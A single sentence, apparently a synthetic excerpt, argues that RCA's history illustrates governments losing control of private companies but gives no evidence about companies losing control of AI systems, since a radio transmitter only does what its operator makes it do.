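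A radio transmitter does only what its operator makes it do, so the history of RCA can show how a government loses control of a private company but offers no evidence about how a company might lose control of an AI system.
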